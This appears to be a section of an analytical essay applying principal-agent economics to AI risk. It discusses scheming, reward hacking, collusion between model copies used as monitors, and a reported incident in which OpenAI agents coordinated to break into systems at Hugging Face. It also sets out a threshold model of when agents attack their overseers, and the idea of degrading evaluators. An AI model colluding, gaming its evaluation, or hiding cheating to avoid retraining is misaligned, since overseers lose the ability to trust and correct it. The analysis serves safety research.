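In an answer published in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020), Christiano said he expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents, not enormous ones, and to grow rich on them as a class, which would give humanity a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could get richer and still lose something important, because they also care about their share of influence over the future.

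Agency rents are therefore too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots the principal. The economics of agency can measure how much she earned, but the shooting doesn't count as rent.

Agency rents also leave out harm to anyone who is neither principal nor agent. In the Colombian killings, soldiers murdered people for rewards as small as 15 days' leave. Measured in agency rents, that leave is a trivial loss to the army, and the victims' deaths are not counted.

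Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively for models in which the agent is more capable than the principal, and asked several specialists in contract theory. They found two. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists rarely need such a model for the questions they ask. So one reason nobody has found smarter agents to be worse is that very few people have studied agents who are smarter than the principal.

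The results are also brittle. Economists have proved few general facts about the best contract, and a finding from one model often doesn't hold in another. That is a good reason not to treat "modest rents" as a general law. But most theories depend on their assumptions, and the brittleness of these results isn't evidence that Christiano is right.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the miner can salt the mine so that every barren day looks like a strike, and the owner has never thought of this. She pays the $120 bonus every day, gets the output of an idle miner, and keeps $880, which is less than she would have had with no bonus. A more harmful action she hadn't thought of could cause a much larger loss. Economists' silence about such cases is not evidence that they can't happen. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett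 about a case in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, without realizing that one way to do it would kill everyone. He replied that economists may ignore such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately.

For escalation, though, the most important assumption is that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about AI risk, had raised this objection to Hanson. Carlier and Davidson accept that the assumption fails if AI becomes too powerful to punish, but they think people would promptly stop using AI that they couldn't hold to an agreement. The human cases give some reason to doubt that. For years, Moscow kept paying for Uzbek cotton that didn't exist, and a principal may not learn that enforcement has failed if its overseer has been captured.

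Economic models that assume a working court also assume that nobody has compromised the overseer. The finding of modest losses is therefore good evidence about agents whose overseers have not been compromised, but little evidence about how likely overseers are to stay that way. Tirole's model of collusion, which closely fits the case of the Gujarat auditors, is one of the exceptions to this assumption, and in its simplest version the supervisor's reports become worthless.

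Progress since the industrial revolution also poses a problem for Christiano's prediction. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that people have used more proxies for what they want and optimized them harder over that period, while life has kept getting better. This counts against the idea that heavy use of imperfect measures must end badly, but it's weaker evidence about what happens when the people doing the measuring can no longer follow what the agents are doing.

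### Carrots, sticks and hidden goals

Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the economics applies to AI. Noam Kolt, a law professor, thinks that the problems carry over better than the remedies. An employer can offer a manager shares in the company or threaten to sue her, but in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that such incentives suit AI badly because an AI agent needn't care about money. Developers could perhaps give it a financial interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that employers are trying to avoid.

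Kolt also thinks that AI agents often fail through incompetence where people fail through disloyalty. A customer service agent that gives out the wrong refund policy isn't pursuing anything. Incompetence surely explains many everyday failures, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents were very competent and in at least one case noted that the attack was outside their task. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing.

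Rauba and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that language models fit economists' assumptions better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to maximize an objective. They focus mainly on systems where one AI assigns work to others. The AI in charge doesn't have all the information the others have, since each works from its own limited text, and the reasoning a model shows may not be the reasoning it used.

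They then divide scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals, into two economic problems. An AI that secretly works against its task is like an employee who shirks when nobody is looking, which economists call moral hazard. An AI that behaves well only until people trust it is like a dealer who hides a used car's faults, which is adverse selection. Closer supervision helps with the first problem but much less with the second, where the AI behaves well precisely because people are watching.

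English hospitals had a mild version of the dealer's problem when managers with good figures earned freedom from detailed control. Christiano expects a severe version with AI. He argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence.

The economic framework is useful for predicting what an AI with hidden goals would do, but not for establishing whether AI systems have such goals. Much of the evidence that Rauba and colleagues cite comes from staged scenarios, such as ones in which a model learns that its operators are about to replace it.

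### Ambition, laziness and fear

People bring their ambitions to work. At least one Colombian colonel seems to have wanted to be a general before he was in a position to inflate body counts, and Fannie Mae had political power before the earliest period for which investigators can show that its accounts were false. A language model has no career, and whatever it's disposed to pursue comes from the human writing it learned from and from its later training. This is somewhat reassuring, because much of the power-seeking in the human cases seems to have come from people who already had power or wanted it.

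But scores can also shape an AI more deeply than they shape a person. A bonus changes what a manager does this quarter but probably does little to change what she cares about, whereas training changes the model itself. The human cases include no good example of gaming that made someone want power for the first time, but this is less reassuring for an AI, because its dispositions come largely from whatever scored well in training.

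Laziness is an underrated safeguard against people moving from gaming metrics to acquiring power. The American managers who chose a quiet life over building empires seem to have been avoiding effort and unpleasantness, and there is little reason to expect an AI agent to do the same. Soviet directors who couldn't meet the plan typically claimed to have only just met it and went no further, while OpenAI's agents, many of which had impossible tasks, kept working on the problem for days.

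Fear is more complicated because it can both deter people from attacking overseers and drive them to it. Someone who threatens a witness risks prison, which must stop many people who would otherwise do it. An AI agent can't go to prison, so it lacks that restraint. But people in Atlanta and Colombia attacked overseers because they feared exposure of past lies or murders, and an agent whose run ends when it submits its answer has no ten-year fraud to hide. Developers could accidentally recreate this motive by retraining or retiring every model they catch cheating. A model that became disposed to avoid this would have a reason to hide its cheating.

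Some people have stronger scruples than others, which helps overseers because a large fraud usually involves someone who will object. Michael Milstead, a principal in Atlanta, spoke up about inflated scores, and Michelle Skinner took her doubts to Fannie Mae's chief operating officer. Copies of a single model are likely to have similar scruples, so a developer can't count on one of them to object. A few of OpenAI's agents refused particular steps on ethical grounds, but the great majority of those already established on the message board joined the attack.

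### Training, copies and short lives

A school board can dismiss a teacher who cheats but can't change her character, whereas developers can retrain a model and try several kinds of training on different copies to see which works. Training can also do damage, since a model can learn to cheat from a badly written test. And it can hide a problem without removing it, as when safety training improved the behavior of Anthropic's model in conversation but not in its work as an agent.

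Copies of an AI model might find it easier to work together than people do. Each of the ten thousand teachers in the earlier example was better off leaving the campaign to others. If ten thousand copies of a model respond to the same situation in the same way, either nearly all of them will contribute or nearly none will, and which copy benefits may make no difference to how they act. Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results might help the other agents.

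Copying could also help the principal. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition between AI agents might be fierce because a developer can easily run another copy, and that this would hold down the agents' rents. That depends on the copies competing with each other. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage, and the little evidence from OpenAI's agents points more towards cooperation, although some of them put their own scores first.

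Using one copy to check another looks especially risky. Plants in Gujarat seem to have found it harder to bribe an unfamiliar auditor than to keep paying their usual one. Two copies of the same model have never met either, but each may respond to the other's request as it would want its own to be answered. Kolt raises a related problem with agents that create other agents to help them. It's unclear whether a helper should report to the AI that made it or to the human in charge, who probably knows much less about what is going on.

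Most human managers expect to keep their jobs next year, so they can benefit later from winning over an auditor now. Many AI agents stop running as soon as they finish a task. Carlier and Davidson note that a system switched off after each run will struggle to carry its gains forward, which should discourage slow, resource-intensive efforts to gain control. But such an agent also has no reputation to protect, and Hanson lists impatience as another factor that makes agency problems harder.

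A short run doesn't always mean a short horizon, either. OpenAI's agents left messages and files for one another, so the group could keep using discoveries after the agents that made them had stopped running. An assistant that keeps notes for months would be more like a human employee.

Developers can rerun an AI agent thousands of times, change one detail, and read what it writes to itself as it works. Overseers in the human cases could do nothing comparable. Prosecutors couldn't, for example, rerun Beverly Hall's twelve years in Atlanta with a different bonus scheme. But Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring an AI is impractical if it takes longer than doing the task. When they wrote, in January 2026, models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier, and models can now complete even longer tasks.

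In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single test, and nobody followed up the early signs of trouble for weeks.

### How cheaply an AI can reach its overseer

In the threshold model from the Colombian case, an officer attacks the court only when he has enough at stake to make it worthwhile. An AI agent's stakes are roughly how strongly its training and instructions push it towards a high score, and how much more it could score without the overseer. The table applies the model to the differences between AI agents and people. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

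| Feature of AI agents | Stakes | Cost of acting on an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| No career or earlier ambitions | Lower | No clear effect |
| No fear of prison | Lower, with less to cover up | Lower |
| No dislike of long, dull work | No clear effect | Lower |
| Training that rewards cheating | Higher | Lower, with practice |
| Training that instils scruples | Lower | Higher |
| Copies that cooperate | Higher, if each cares about the others' scores | Lower, because they share the work |
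| Short runs without memory | Lower | Higher |
| Inspection and reruns | No clear effect | Higher, if somebody looks |
| Growing skill at hacking | No clear effect | Lower |

Skill may deserve the most attention because it improves with every generation of models. In the Colombian example, an attack cost 6 and was worthwhile once the stakes passed 5. The gain grows with the square of the stakes, so cutting the cost by three-quarters, to 1.5, halves the threshold to 2.5. A new model could therefore start attacking overseers without any new goals, because it's better at breaking into computers. If so, a clean record for last year's model, or for this year's model in a test where the overseer was out of reach, is weak evidence of what the new one will do.

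This prediction assumes that even a small attack takes substantial effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes one that might take almost none, in which an agent produces work that is harder to assess accurately and never touches the evaluator. The paper calls this the "Campbell regime", in contrast to a "Goodhart regime" in which the agent games a fixed evaluation without weakening it. Measuring more can help a developer in the Goodhart regime, but it may fail in the Campbell regime because a capable agent could weaken the evaluation faster than the developer strengthens it.

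The paper offers this as a conjecture, in which the change would come once agents are capable enough to degrade the evaluation. There would still be a threshold, but of skill, and an agent past it might do some damage even with little at stake. People similarly overwhelm inspectors with paperwork, but it takes them much longer to produce than an AI, which can write thousands of pages in an afternoon.

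The threshold model also assumes an agent that weighs what it could gain against what it could lose, and AI agents may not be that calculating. One of OpenAI's agents said it carried on because its peers were doing it. If habits from training or the example of other agents matter more than any calculation, a careless remark on a message board might affect behavior much more than a small increase in the stakes. Unlike researchers studying Colombian colonels, developers can test this by raising the stakes step by step, making the overseer easier to reach, and counting the attacks at each setting.

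### What the human cases can predict

The parts of the human record that depend on the situation should carry over to AI best. In Gujarat, for example, new rules made auditors more honest without changing what the plant owners wanted. A fairly direct equivalent for AI is a setup in which the agent can't choose or alter its checker, the checker gains nothing from a good result, and someone else checks a random sample of the checker's verdicts.

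The conditions that accompanied escalation in organizations also have counterparts in AI. Gaming should be more likely to spread where an agent can access the system that scores it, and where it has earlier cheating to conceal. The human cases suggest that the people in charge matter too. A company that sells AI models wants them to score well, so an employee who finds that a good score is false may be as unwelcome as a Soviet party secretary who exposed false harvest figures from his own province. OpenAI did let outsiders study the July break-in, however, which is closer to what Arne Duncan did in Chicago than to what Beverly Hall did in Atlanta. In the human cases that came to light, an authority outside the gamers' control had to step in before the gaming ended, and nothing about AI makes such intervention less likely to be necessary.

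Nobody knows what share of companies that game their figures go on to act against an overseer. Even if that share were known, AI agents differ from executives in too many ways for it to apply to them.

The organizational cases are also a poor guide to whether an AI wants anything beyond its score. What people wanted could be inferred from what they did when no false number was at risk. Fannie Mae's power-seeking looks open-ended because it fought a rule about who could chair its board, which had nothing to do with hiding bad accounts. But most people would expect executives to want such things whether or not they had ever gamed a metric. Nobody has a comparable expectation for an AI, because its wants, if it has any, depend on how its developers trained it. They can only be found by studying the AI itself.
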